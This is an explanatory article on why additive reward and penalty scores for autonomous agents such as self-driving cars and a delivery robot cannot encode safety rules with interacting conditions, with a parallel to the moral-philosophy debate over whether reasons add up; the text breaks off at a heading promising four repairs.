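# Encoding safety rules with several interacting conditions in additive penalties and rewards for autonomous agents

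## Additive scores and rules with several conditions

An additive score rates the behaviour of an autonomous agent, such as a self-driving car or a delivery robot, by giving each hazard a number and adding the numbers up. If running a red light adds 1 point and leaving the road adds 3, a car that does both at once gets 4. Engineers use such scores to train agents and to choose between candidate plans. Many safety rules, however, depend on several conditions together. For example, "Do not move fast while a person is close" forbids only the combination of speed and closeness to people. Designers of autonomous agents have to work out how to write such a rule into a score, and what to use instead when a sum is inadequate.

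### Agents, rewards and weights

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical feedback. The program is the *agent*. At each step it is in some situation, takes an action and receives a number, the *reward*, which is positive for good results and negative for bad ones. The agent's *policy* gives the probability of each action in each situation. A *trajectory* is one whole course of events, from the first situation and action to the last. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, define the *return* of a trajectory as the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

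G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, which is at least 0 and less than 1. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over all the trajectories the policy might produce.

A penalty is a negative reward added to the same total as all other rewards, while a *cost* is added to a separate total. In *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), every step of a trajectory yields both a reward and a cost, which are summed separately. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that keeping two totals separates "what we want" from "what must not happen".

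Rewards for driving usually have many ingredients. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, sort them into safety, progress, comfort and compliance with traffic rules, and write the general form as

r = w₁·r(safety) + w₂·r(progress) + w₃·r(comfort) + w₄·r(rules)

Each w is a *weight*, a number that sets how much its term matters relative to the others. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khan Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers about 100 papers that use CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Most of these papers leave out the weights and simply add the terms. They tend to use similar terms, and collision penalties, speed control and deviation from the lane centre are among the most frequent.

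A recent example shows the numbers. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, trained a driving policy in a simulator where copies of the policy share the road with one another. The reward at each step is a weighted sum. Some of its terms, with the weights for a careful driver, are these:

| Term | When it applies | Contribution at one step |
|---|---|---|
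| Collision | the car hits another vehicle | −(3.0 + 0.1 × speed) |
| Off-road | the car leaves the drivable area | −3.0 |
| Red light | the car runs a red light | −1.0 |
| Comfort | forward acceleration or braking exceeds 3 m/s² | −0.05 |
| Comfort | sideways acceleration exceeds 3 m/s² | −0.05 |
| Progress | the car moves along its lane faster than 2.5 m/s | about +0.00075 |
| Goal | the car comes within 5 m of its destination | +1 |

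A car that brakes hard and still runs a red light receives −1.0 − 0.05 = −1.05 from these two hazards. The penalty for running the light is 1.0 whether or not the car brakes hard.

Reward weights visibly change how an agent drives. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, produced aggressive, normal and cautious drivers from a single trained policy by changing only ten reward coefficients, which the policy receives as part of its input. The fixed part of the collision penalty is 0.2 for the aggressive driver and 3.0 for the other two. The aggressive drivers tended to go faster and overtake more often. The coefficients gave only loose control, however, and one normal driver failed to complete a left turn, though no coefficient was set to cause this. Sisask (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, drew each driver's collision weight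 at random between 0 and 1 and reports a wider range of behaviour. Some drivers put avoiding collisions above everything else, while others largely ignore collisions and concentrate on keeping to the centre of the lane.

### Adding across hazards and adding across time

A return contains two sums. At each moment, the designer adds the scores for each hazard, such as one for the red light and one for the braking. The return then adds these totals over time. The two sums can go wrong separately, but they are easy to confuse because the result is a single number.

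Adding penalties over time can make many small faults count as much as one large one. With the weights of Rowe and colleagues, a ride that breaks one comfort limit at every step loses 0.05 per step. After sixty steps, or 18 seconds in their training set-up, it has lost 3.0, as much as the fixed part of a collision penalty (ignoring the discount factor, which changes the figure slightly). It is fair to ask whether 18 seconds of rough driving should count as much as a crash, but that question is separate from how two hazards combine at one instant.

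Adding up rewards over time also cannot capture every task. Abel, Littman, Precup, Singh and others (2021) studied Markov rewards, which depend only on the current step and not on the earlier history. They considered tasks specified as a set of acceptable behaviours, an ordering of behaviours, or an ordering of trajectories, and proved that each type includes some tasks that no Markov reward can capture.

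The difficulty with "not fast while a person is close" arises earlier, within a single moment. Call a *condition* any statement about a situation that is either true, which counts as 1, or false, which counts as 0. With conditions x₁ to xₙ, an additive score has the form

S = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where w₀ is a fixed amount that applies in every situation. When condition x₁ changes from false to true, the score changes by w₁. It changes by exactly that amount in every situation, whatever the other conditions happen to be. That property is what makes additive scores easy to read and adjust, since a designer can set one weight without thinking about the rest.

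### Three uses of a score

How much a designer should demand of a score depends on what happens to the number afterwards.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the exact sizes of penalties and rewards matter because the agent trades them off against each other. Muslimani and colleagues give an example with three trajectories, in which safe driving has a return of 10, staying parked has 0, and crashing has −50. A policy that drives safely nine times in ten and crashes the tenth time has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so an agent that maximises return will choose it over staying parked. If crashing has a return of −100 instead, the same policy has an expected return of −1, and the agent will stay parked. The decision changes at −90, although safe driving is the best outcome and crashing the worst in both versions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out that even with a penalty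 of −100 for a collision, an agent may still choose to collide if it expects enough reward elsewhere.

Other systems need only the ranking of outcomes. One of the planners that Distelzweig and colleagues tested generates fifteen candidate trajectories, scores each for rule compliance, progress and comfort, and follows the one with the highest score. Doubling every score, or changing the scores in any other way that keeps the candidates in the same order, would not affect the choice. The order is enough because the planner treats the predicted result of each candidate as certain. When outcomes are uncertain, as with the one-in-ten crash, exact values matter again. Rulebooks, which order rules by priority, also work by ranking.

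The third use is a yes-or-no decision. A *threshold* is a limit on a penalty score above which the system rejects an action, whatever its benefits. If the limit is 5, penalties of 6 and 600 have the same effect, and so do penalties of 0 and 4. The designer has wide freedom in choosing the weights, as long as they put every forbidden action above the limit and every permitted action at or below it.

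Some thresholds apply to whole policies rather than to single actions. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* treats a policy as acceptable if its expected total cost does not exceed a fixed limit. With a limit of 1, a policy that incurs no cost on nine trajectories and a cost of 10 on the tenth still passes, because its average cost is 1. A limit of 1 on each trajectory would rule out the tenth. Judging how strict a system is therefore requires knowing what quantity its threshold limits.

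### Kinds of rule

Rules with several conditions come in a few recurring shapes, all of them familiar from daily life.

A *conjunctive rule* has the form "not A and B together". Drinking wine at dinner is allowed and so is driving home, but a guest who does both breaks the rule. An *exception* is a condition that switches off a rule which would otherwise apply: a café admits no dogs unless the dog is a guide dog. Under an either-but-not-both rule, trouble comes when exactly one of two conditions holds. Two people moving a table laden with dishes can both lift or both leave it standing, and the dishes slide only if one lifts alone. (Some rules of this shape run the other way and require exactly one of two things, as when a set menu includes soup or salad. Compliance and violation then change places.)

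For two conditions, the following table marks with a 1 the situations that violate each rule.

| A | B | Not A and B together | Not A, unless B | Trouble if exactly one holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The remaining shape is the "at most k of n" rule, which allows up to k of n conditions to hold at once. For example, a kitchen circuit may carry any two of the kettle, toaster, microwave and heater, but any third appliance blows the fuse. With k = 1 and n = 2, this is the conjunctive rule again.

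These rules all involve *interaction*, meaning that the effect of one condition on the verdict depends on whether another condition holds. For example, whether bringing a dog into the café is a violation depends on the kind of dog.

Designers of driving rewards already write interactions into individual terms, often without giving them a special name. In the reward of Distelzweig and colleagues, the agent earns its goal bonus only if it is both near the goal and slow enough. For the cautious driver the limits are 2 m and 5 m/s, so passing right over the goal at 8 m/s earns no bonus. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a reward in which speed counts only while the car is heading in the correct direction. The collision penalty of Rowe and colleagues grows with speed, which addresses an objection from Abouelazm and colleagues that a flat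 penalty treats a minor low-speed bump like hitting a pedestrian at high speed. Because this penalty for speed applies only during a collision, it is an interaction between speed and collision. A reward can therefore be a sum of terms without being an additive score in the strict sense, where each contribution depends on one condition alone.

### The delivery robot

In a simple example, a delivery robot travels along pavements. Condition A is true when the robot moves faster than 1 m/s, and condition B is true when a person is within 2 m of it. Neither condition is a fault in itself, because the robot has to move fast on empty stretches to deliver on time and cannot avoid passing close to people on a busy street. The designer wants a penalty of 10 when both conditions are true, and no penalty otherwise.

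| A: faster than 1 m/s | B: person within 2 m | Situation | Penalty due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | slow, nobody near | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | fast, nobody near | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | slow, person near | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | fast, person near | 10 |

Suppose the designer can use only an additive score, S = w₀ + w₁A + w₂B, with one weight for speed and one for the presence of a person. Can any choice of w₀, w₁ and w₂ reproduce the last column exactly in all four rows?

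A designer who only wants a ranking could look for weights that put the fourth situation last and leave the other three tied. If the score is used for a yes-or-no check, it would be enough to find weights and a threshold that only the fourth situation's score exceeds.

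## What a weighted sum of hazards can and cannot represent

The delivery robot should receive a penalty of 10 for moving fast with a person within 2 m, and no penalty in the other three combinations of speed and distance. No choice of weights in an additive score achieves this. The reason is clearest from how the robot behaves when it maximizes reward.

### The decision to speed

Suppose the robot receives a reward of 4 for each step it moves fast, because the parcel arrives sooner. The designer sets a penalty of p for moving fast and a penalty of q for a person being present. Assume for now that the robot controls only its speed, not who walks past.

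| | Result if fast | Result if slow | Gain from speeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody near | 4 − p | 0 | 4 − p |
| Person near | 4 − p − q | −q | 4 − p |

Beside a person, the robot incurs the penalty q at either speed, so even raising q to 1,000 would not affect its choice of speed. Its gain from speeding is 4 − p whether or not anyone is near, so it speeds everywhere if p is below 4 and nowhere if p is above 4. Under the intended penalty, speeding would gain 4 on an empty pavement and 4 − 10 = −6 beside a person, so the robot would slow down only beside people.

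A designer with only p and q can still choose the error that loses less reward, which depends on how busy the street is. Let m be the share of steps at which a person is near, and suppose every fast step near someone incurs the full penalty of 10. A robot that always speeds then averages a reward of 4 − 10m per step, one that never speeds averages 0, and one that follows the rule averages 4(1 − m).

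| Share of steps with a person near | Always fast | Never fast | Follows the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 0 | 3.6 |
| 40% | 0 | 0 | 2.4 |
| 70% | −3 | 0 | 1.2 |

If a designer tunes p for the best average result on a quiet street, the robot will speed past everyone it meets.

Now let the robot control its distance too. Say that passing close to a person earns 3, because it saves a detour.

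| Option | Result under the intended penalty | Result with charges p and q |
|---|---|---|
| Slow, with a detour | 0 | 0 |
| Fast, with a detour | 4 | 4 − p |
| Slow, passing close | 3 | 3 − q |
| Fast, passing close | 7 − 10 = −3 | 7 − p − q |

With separate penalties, the robot chooses its speed and its distance independently. It speeds if p is below 4 and passes close if q is below 3. When both choices are open, setting p = 0 and q = 5 makes the robot go fast and keep away from people, which is also the best option under the intended penalty. These values fail when one of the options is missing. If a heavy load keeps the robot slow, it should pass close and earn 3, since a slow pass breaks no rule. With q = 5 it would get 3 − 5 = −2, so it makes a detour around every pedestrian. If the pavement is too narrow for a detour, the robot passes at full speed, because it incurs q at any speed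 and p is 0.

### Matching the four penalties

The same cancellation proves that no weights reproduce the penalty table. Write f(A, B) for the score in each situation, so that f(1,0) is the score for moving fast with nobody near. In any additive score,

f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0)
= (w₀ + w₁ + w₂) − (w₀ + w₁) − (w₀ + w₂) + w₀
= 0

The intended penalties give 10 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 10. Every choice of weights gives 0, so none of them fits.

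This quantity, the *interaction contrast*, measures how much more speed adds to the penalty beside a person than on an empty pavement. With a penalty of 10 for each violation, the contrast is −10 for the rule "not A, unless B" and −20 for the rule that is violated when exactly one condition holds. A sum cannot reproduce those penalties either.

Replacing the weights with curves does not help. A designer might make the speed penalty rise steeply above 1 m/s and the closeness penalty rise steeply below 2 m, then add them to get a score of g(speed) + h(distance). For any two speeds and any two distances, each value of g and each value of h appears in the contrast once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the total is still 0. This holds for curves of any shape, as long as each term depends on only one quantity.

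A zero contrast is also enough to make a score additive. *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* (2026), a paper in economic theory, proves this by a method that goes back to Fishburn (1965). Pick any reference situation (x\*, y\*). If the contrast is always zero, then

u(x, y) = u(x, y\*) + u(x\*, y) − u(x\*, y\*)

and the right-hand side is a sum of a part that depends only on x, a part that depends only on y, and a constant. For the robot, take "slow, nobody near" as the reference. An additive score that is correct in the three harmless situations must give the dangerous one a penalty of 0 + 0 − 0 = 0.

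The proof compares two coin tosses. In the first, heads puts the robot in the situation "fast, person near" and tails in "slow, nobody near". In the second, heads gives "fast, nobody near" and tails "slow, person near". Both tosses make the robot fast with probability one half and put a person near it with probability one half, so any additive score gives them the same expected penalty. Under the intended penalties, the expected penalty is 5 for the first toss and 0 for the second. *Graphical models for preference and utility* (Bacchus and Grove, 2013) describes the general property that, under an additive score, preferences depend only on the probability of each condition by itself, not on correlations between conditions. A rule about speed near people has to account for that correlation, because two robots that each spend half their time moving fast and half their time near people can differ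 greatly in how dangerous they are.

All of this assumes that all four situations can occur. Keeling's *A dilemma for reasons additivity* explicitly makes the matching assumption for moral reasons, that every value of one factor is compatible with every value of the others. If one of the robot's four situations never arises, three weights can always be chosen to match the three remaining penalties. For example, if the robot never moves slowly on an empty pavement, −10 + 10A + 10B gives the right penalty in the other three situations. An engineer who tested this score only on such data would find no errors. But the first time the robot did move slowly with nobody near, perhaps because of a low battery, the score would give it a bonus of 10.

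### The closest fit

A designer might accept an approximation. The usual way to choose one is least squares, which picks the weights that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. For the robot, with the four situations counted equally, the result is

S = −2.5 + 5A + 5B

| Situation | Intended penalty | Fitted penalty | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, nobody near | 0 | −2.5 | 2.5 too low |
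| Fast, nobody near | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 too high |
| Slow, person near | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 too high |
| Fast, person near | 10 | 7.5 | 2.5 too low |

No other weights do better. The intended penalties have an interaction contrast of 10 and any additive score has a contrast of 0, so the errors must have a contrast of 10. The sizes of the four errors therefore add up to at least 10, and the sum of their squares is smallest when each is 2.5 in size. Every additive score also has at least one error of 2.5 or more.

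An error of 2.5 on a scale of 10 is enough to keep this robot from ever moving fast. The fitted score subtracts 5 for speed in every situation, and the reward for speed is only 4.

Counting the situations equally also makes the fit look better than it would if the dangerous situation were rare in the data. Suppose an engineer fits the weights to 100 recorded moments, 33 from each harmless situation and one in which the robot moved fast beside a person. Least squares puts almost all of the error on the dangerous moment, because an error there is counted once, while an error in a harmless situation is counted 33 times. The best fit is about −0.28 + 0.56A + 0.56B. It is nearly right in the harmless situations but gives a penalty of about 0.83 for moving fast beside a person, where the designer wanted 10. The penalty gets closer to zero as the dangerous combination becomes rarer in the data.

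### Getting only the order right

No weights produce the right ranking either, in which "fast, person near" is last and the other three situations tie. Fast and slow must tie when nobody is near, which requires w₁ = 0, but fast must be worse than slow when a person is near, which requires w₁ > 0.

An additive score can represent a ranking of situations only if every group of conditions is *preferentially independent* of the others, meaning that the ranking of the group's possible settings stays the same whatever fixed values the other conditions take. Every additive ranking has this property because, when two situations differ only within the group, the conditions outside it contribute equally to both totals and cannot affect which situation ranks as worse.

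A weighted sum with one fixed weight per factor cannot represent a factor that lowers risk in one setting and raises it in another. Driving at 30 km/h is safer than at 100 km/h outside a school but more dangerous on a motorway, so no single weight for speed can have the right sign in both places.

Checking the conditions one at a time is not enough to show that an additive score can represent a rule. *Multiattribute Auctions Based on Generalized Additive Independence* (2014) distinguishes the independence of a single attribute, which is a natural assumption in many domains, from the more demanding independence of a group, which also requires the trade-offs between its attributes to stay the same when other attributes change. Suppose that making noise is always worse than being quiet, and passing close is always worse than keeping away. By day, passing close is worse than making noise, but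 at night, when people are asleep, noise is worse. Noise and closeness are each independent, but the pair is not, because which fault is worse depends on the time of day. An additive score with fixed weights cannot represent this, since noise would need a smaller weight than closeness by day and a larger one at night.

When every group passes, the ranking has *mutual preferential independence*. Debreu (1959), in *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory*, showed that under certain background conditions this is all an additive ranking needs. Root and Sadler (2026), in *A Theory of Network Games Part I*, give a precise version due to Wakker (1989), with these background conditions:

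- The possible situations form a connected space, which for quantities such as speed and distance means roughly that they vary without gaps.
- The ranking covers every pair of situations and is continuous: if one situation is worse than another, it stays worse after any small enough change to either.
- At least three of the quantities affect the ranking somewhere.

The resulting score is unique apart from the choice of scale and zero points. If only two quantities matter, the theorem also requires the *hexagon condition*. Suppose speed and closeness can each increase by one or two steps. If one step of speed is exactly as bad as one step of closeness, and two steps of speed, two steps of closeness, and one step of each are all equally bad, then the condition requires two steps of speed with one of closeness to be as bad as one step of speed with two of closeness. Any sum satisfies this condition,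 but a ranking of two quantities can pass the independence test and still violate it.

Debreu's theorem does not cover yes-or-no conditions, because they have no values between 0 and 1, and independence guarantees less for them. *Simplicial Complexes Obtained from Qualitative Probability Orders* (2011) recounts a result of Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg (1959) about rankings of sets. Applied to hazards, it covers rankings without ties in which every hazard makes things worse and hazards common to both situations never affect a comparison (independence). Every such ranking has an additive score if there are at most four hazards, but some have none if there are five or more.

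Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg also found the full test, which uses matched lists of situations. In an additive score, two lists have the same total penalty whenever each condition holds equally often in both. It is then impossible for every situation in one list to be at least as bad as its partner in the other, with one of them strictly worse. For the robot, two pairs are enough to show a violation:

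| List 1 | List 2 | Intended comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, person near | Fast, nobody near | List 1 is worse |
| Slow, nobody near | Slow, person near | Tie |

Each list contains one fast situation and one with a person near, so an additive score would give both lists the same total. With more conditions, a violation may show up only in longer lists. Root and Sadler, who study preferences in games, prove that without continuity assumptions, no fixed list length is enough to check every case. A designer who finds that independence fails can therefore rule out an additive score immediately, but a ranking over many yes-or-no conditions may pass the independence test and still have no additive score.

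Small changes to the intended penalties can make the robot's ranking additive. Suppose the designer gives a small penalty of 1 to moving fast on an empty pavement and to passing slowly near a person. The penalties are now 0, 1, 1 and 10, and the score A + B gives 0, 1, 1 and 2, which is the same order. Both changes are necessary. If only moving fast on an empty pavement had the small penalty, closeness would still raise the penalty for a fast robot but not for a slow one, and an additive score can't produce that ranking.

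The sizes are still wrong. The intended contrast is 10 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 8, but a sum still has a contrast of 0. Bacchus and Grove give a similar example, in which a person values being healthy and wealthy at 5, only healthy at 2, only wealthy at 1, and neither at 0. Giving 2 points for health and 1 for wealth produces the right order, with scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0. But two gambles can each offer an even chance of health and an even chance of wealth and still differ in value to this person. In the first, all four combinations are equally likely, so the expected value is (5 + 2 + 1 + 0)/4 = 2. In the second, the person gets either both or neither, so it is (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5. The person prefers the second gamble, but the additive score rates both at 1.5.

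The wrong sizes matter once the robot weighs the penalty against its earnings. With the score A + B, speeding adds 1 to the penalty everywhere and 4 to the earnings, so the robot speeds past people again. To follow the rule, it would need a speeding penalty below 4 on an empty pavement and above 4 beside a person, and changing the units of the score cannot produce both. The right order is therefore enough only for a planner that considers only safety and treats outcomes as certain.

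### Adding a limit

A score has to meet much weaker requirements when it is used only for a yes-or-no check. For example, the robot could compute 5A + 5B and reject any action that scores above 7.5. The four situations score 0, 5, 5 and 10, so the robot may move fast or pass close to a person but may not do both. The reward of 4 for moving fast must be left out of this total, because it could bring a forbidden action back under the limit.

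Several other rules fit this form. For "not A, unless B", the score 5A − 5B with a limit of 2.5 rejects A alone, which scores 5, and accepts A with B, which scores 0. For "at most k of n", the designer gives every condition a weight of 1 and sets the limit at k.

A rule that some weighted sum and limit can reproduce is *linearly separable*. If the four situations are drawn as the corners of a square, with A running across and B running up, a weighted sum with a limit divides the square with a straight line and rejects everything on one side. One line can cut off the corner where both conditions hold. The either-but-not-both rule requires separating one pair of diagonally opposite corners from the other pair, which no single straight line can do. Keeling notes that this is a well-known problem in machine learning and cites Minsky and Papert's work of 1969.

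The algebra is short. Take the two people moving a table laden with dishes, who have an accident only if exactly one of them lifts. Give the conditions "the person on the left lifts" and "the person on the right lifts" the weights a and b, and let t be the limit. (A fixed amount w₀ would only shift the limit, so the proof can leave it out.) The score must satisfy four inequalities:

1. Neither lifts, which is safe: 0 ≤ t
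2. Only the left lifts, which is an accident: a > t
3. Only the right lifts, which is an accident: b > t
4. Both lift, which is safe: a + b ≤ t

Adding inequalities 2 and 3 gives a + b > 2t. Combined with inequality 4, this means t > 2t, so t is negative, which contradicts inequality 1. Therefore no weights, even negative ones, satisfy all four inequalities.

Keeling's example is a bomb that explodes if a switch in London and a switch in Chicago have opposite settings. Two villains each plan to flip one of the switches, so people should panic if exactly one villain succeeds. Keeling writes −1 instead of 0 for a false condition and sets the limit for panic at zero. People have no reason to panic if both villains succeed or both fail, which requires w₁ + w₂ < 0 and −w₁ − w₂ < 0 respectively. Adding these inequalities gives the contradiction 0 < 0. Keeling uses the example to lead up to a separate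 dilemma for the view that moral reasons add up.

Of the 16 yes-or-no patterns for two conditions, 14 are linearly separable. The exceptions are "exactly one holds" and its opposite, "both or neither". The share falls quickly as conditions are added, to 104 of 256 patterns for three conditions and 1,882 of 65,536, or under 3%, for four. These counts exaggerate the practical problem, since most of the patterns are not rules that anyone would write. But designers very commonly combine two ordinary conjunctive rules, as in "A and B, or C and D", and the result is not linearly separable.

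Give the robot a second rule: it must not be on a road crossing while the pedestrian light is red. Let C be "the robot is on a crossing" and D "the light is red". The robot now breaks a rule if "(A and B) or (C and D)" is true. Each rule on its own is linearly separable. Suppose that a single sum with weights a, b, c and d and a single limit t could represent both. The two violations must exceed the limit:

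- Moving fast beside a person: a + b > t
- Being on a crossing at a red light: c + d > t

Two harmless situations must not exceed it:

- Moving fast over an empty crossing on green: a + c ≤ t
- Waiting slowly beside a person at a red light: b + d ≤ t

The first pair of inequalities gives a + b + c + d > 2t, and the second pair gives a + b + c + d ≤ 2t, so the four inequalities cannot all hold.

The same argument applies to two more harmless situations, moving fast along the pavement while the light is red (a + d) and crossing slowly beside a person on green (b + c). A designer who wants to catch both violations must therefore reject at least one harmless situation from each pair. With weights of 5 for speed, 5 for a nearby person, 2 for the crossing and 6 for the red light, and a limit of 7.5, the designer rejects only one from each pair. The violations score 10 and 8, which are both over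 the limit. But moving fast along the pavement while the light is red and waiting at a red light beside a person both score 11, so the robot could never wait at the kerb with other people for the light to change.

Using two separate sums avoids the false alarms caused by adding the hazards of both rules into one safety total. The robot checks 5A + 5B against a limit of 7.5, checks 5C + 5D against a separate limit of 7.5, and rejects the action if either sum exceeds its limit.

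### Choosing the conditions

These limits do not apply to rewards in general. In the standard reinforcement learning set-up, the reward can depend on the whole current state, including the robot's speed and the positions of everyone around it. A designer can assign a reward of −10 to every state in which the robot is moving fast near a person, and 0 to all others. A reward that depends on the whole state can express any rule about that state, though rules about the order of events over time raise further difficulties.

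The limits proved above apply to weighted sums over a particular list of conditions, such as "fast" and "person near". A table with one value for every full situation has no such limits, but with n yes-or-no conditions it needs 2ⁿ entries, while a weighted sum needs n + 1 numbers. For twenty conditions, that is 1,048,576 entries compared with 21 numbers. Bacchus and Grove similarly note that, in principle, every possible state of the world might need its own utility value. Many states may share a value, but Bacchus and Grove warn that designers cannot count on this in general.

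Changing the list of conditions is usually more practical than filling in the table. Let E be the single condition "the robot is moving faster than 1 m/s with a person within 2 m". The score 10E reproduces the intended penalties exactly and is additive because it has only one term. The usual fix is to add E to a sum that already contains A and B, which makes E an interaction term. E can be true only when A and B both are, so the three conditions cannot vary independently, and the proof that the contrast must be zero no longer applies.

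Designers can easily make a score additive by choosing suitable conditions, so additivity alone is not very informative. For example, a designer could use the single condition "the robot is breaking a rule" and give it a weight of 10. That score is additive and always right, but the test for the condition has to encode all the rules. Whether a sum can represent a rule therefore depends on which conditions are available. In a real system, this depends partly on what the sensors and perception software can report. If a robot cannot detect people, no combination of its conditions can represent a rule that depends on whether a person is nearby.

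The designer could replace speed and distance with the time the robot would take to reach the person at its present speed, which is distance divided by speed, and penalise anything under a fixed number of seconds. One term then covers both conditions, but the rule changes slightly. At 1.5 m/s with someone 1.9 m ahead, the robot would reach them in about 1.3 seconds, and it breaks the original rule. At 0.9 m/s with someone 0.9 m ahead, it would reach them in 1 second, but it is slow enough to comply with the original rule. Any time limit that catches the first case also catches the second, so the designer has to decide whether the new rule is an improvement.

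Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, try to have a robot learn suitable quantities from people. In their main example, a kitchen robot should keep its distance from the stove when the stove is hot, but can ignore it when the stove is off. A sum with one weight for distance and another for heat would fail in the same way as the delivery robot's. They replace the distance with a *calibrated feature*, a number that the robot computes from the distance and the rest of the situation. When the stove is off, every distance gets the same value. The reward can then remain a weighted sum of calibrated features, with weights that express how much the user cares about, for example, avoiding heat compared with keeping liquids away from a laptop.

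To learn a calibrated feature, the robot shows a person two situations and asks in which one it respects that feature better, or whether they are equal. With simulated users, the method reached the same accuracy as a comparison method that learned several tasks at once, using about a tenth as many preference questions. When only five to ten questions were available, its accuracy was up to 15% better. However, the experimenters had built the simulated users' true rewards as weighted sums of calibrated features, which is the structure the method looks for. In a separate study, twelve people were able to teach the robot their own preferences, which differed from person to person. The method learns how a feature should change with the situation, but the researchers still had to choose the starting features, such as the distance to the stove and the angle of a cup.

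## The parallel dispute in moral philosophy over whether reasons add up

Moral philosophers disagree about whether the rightness of an act is a kind of sum. On the additive view, each relevant feature counts for or against an act with a certain weight, and a person should do the act if the reasons for it outweigh the reasons against. For example, a promise to visit a friend counts in favour of going, and a sore throat counts against it. Critics argue that reasons can change one another's weight, much as a nearby person changes how much a robot's speed matters.

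### Contrast arguments

In 1975 James Rachels used two stories to argue that killing is in itself no worse than letting someone die. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones sets out to do the same, but finds the boy unconscious in the water and leaves him to drown. Rachels expected readers to agree that Smith behaves no worse than Jones. Because the stories differ only in that Smith kills and Jones lets die, he concluded that this difference has no moral weight in itself. If killings are typically worse than cases of letting die, something else must explain why.

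Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, criticised this style of reasoning, which he called a *contrast argument*. Other critics deny that the two stories match. Scott Hill, for example, points out that Jones could have either killed the boy or let him die, while Smith had no chance merely to let him die. Kagan's objection applies even if the stories match perfectly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains that Rachels needs the premise that if a factor matters at all, it makes a difference in every pair of cases that differ only in that factor. Kagan traced this premise to what he called the Additive Assumption, that the status of an act is "the net balance or sum" of the separate effects of its factors. If factors add up, a factor with any weight changes every total by the same amount, so one pair of cases is enough to measure it.

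One of Kagan's objections is that a different pair of cases can support the opposite conclusion. Suppose a doctor saves five patients with a treatment whose fumes kill a sixth in the next room. Another doctor treats five patients first, and a sixth dies before she can reach him. In both cases five people live, one dies, and nobody wants the death, yet many people would judge the first doctor's act much worse. Rachels's method would then imply that killing is worse in itself than letting die, which contradicts the conclusion he drew from the bathtub cases. A defender of contrast arguments has to find a hidden difference in one of the pairs or give up the inference.

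Kagan also asked why the factors should be added rather than, for example, multiplied. Suppose the wrongness of an act were the product of two numbers, one for the type of act (2 for killing, 1 for letting die) and one for the circumstances. If the circumstances score 10, killing scores 20 and letting die scores 10. If the circumstances score 0, both acts score 0. Finding killing and letting die equally wrong in one pair of cases would then not show that they are equally wrong in other circumstances.

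### Additivity and atomism

The additive view usually combines two claims. The first, *additivity*, is that the total is the sum of what each factor contributes in the situation at hand. The second, *atomism*, is that a factor contributes the same weight, in the same direction, in every situation. The opposite of atomism is *holism*. *A Holist Balance Scale* (Tucker, 2022) gives the example of a promise, which is normally a reason to do what one promised but may be no reason if it was made under force. Frances Kamm defends a similar idea, the Principle of Contextual Interaction, according to which a property can behave differently in different contexts.

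The delivery robot's additive score assumes both atomism and additivity, because each condition has one fixed weight. Tucker instead lets the weights vary with the situation and still adds them up. It is less clear whether anyone can keep atomism and give up additivity. In the product above, the factor for killing is always 2, but killing raises the result by 10 in one setting and by 0 in another. Whether its contribution stays the same depends on whether the contribution is the factor or the increase.

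### Keeling's dilemma

The model Keeling attacks is both additive and atomistic. It is a weighted sum with a threshold of zero, in which an absent factor has the value −1 instead of 0. The absence of a reason therefore counts against an act exactly as much as its presence counts in favour.

Keeling argues that this model cannot handle two ordinary kinds of case. In the first, two reasons are enough only when combined. For example, you are meeting a secret agent in a pub and know only that she will wear a grey trench coat and a Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament badge. You should believe that the woman in the corner is the agent only if she is wearing both. In the second kind, either reason is enough on its own. If you need baked beans and a purple scarf, you should go into a shop if it sells either.

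| Factors present | Total with both weights at 1 | Act, if both are needed? | Act, if one suffices? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | yes | yes |
| Only the first | 0 | no | yes |
| Only the second | 0 | no | yes |
| Neither | −2 | no | no |

With weights w₁ and w₂, the total is w₁ − w₂ when only the first factor is present and w₂ − w₁ when only the second is. These totals are negatives of each other, so unless both are zero, one is above the threshold and the other below it. But each kind of case requires the same answer in both situations, so the weights must be equal and both totals are ties. The model fits only the secret agent if a tie means "do not act", and only the shop if it means "act".

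An additivist could deny that one of these kinds of case exists, but Keeling argues that either denial creates a problem for the view. If two sufficient reasons never occur together, something must prevent it, and the obvious explanation is that one reason disables the other, which contradicts atomism. If two insufficient reasons never combine into a sufficient one, the theory has little need for addition, because "act if you have a sufficient reason" would be simpler.

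### Attempts to repair the model

Keeling considers four changes to the model and rejects them all.

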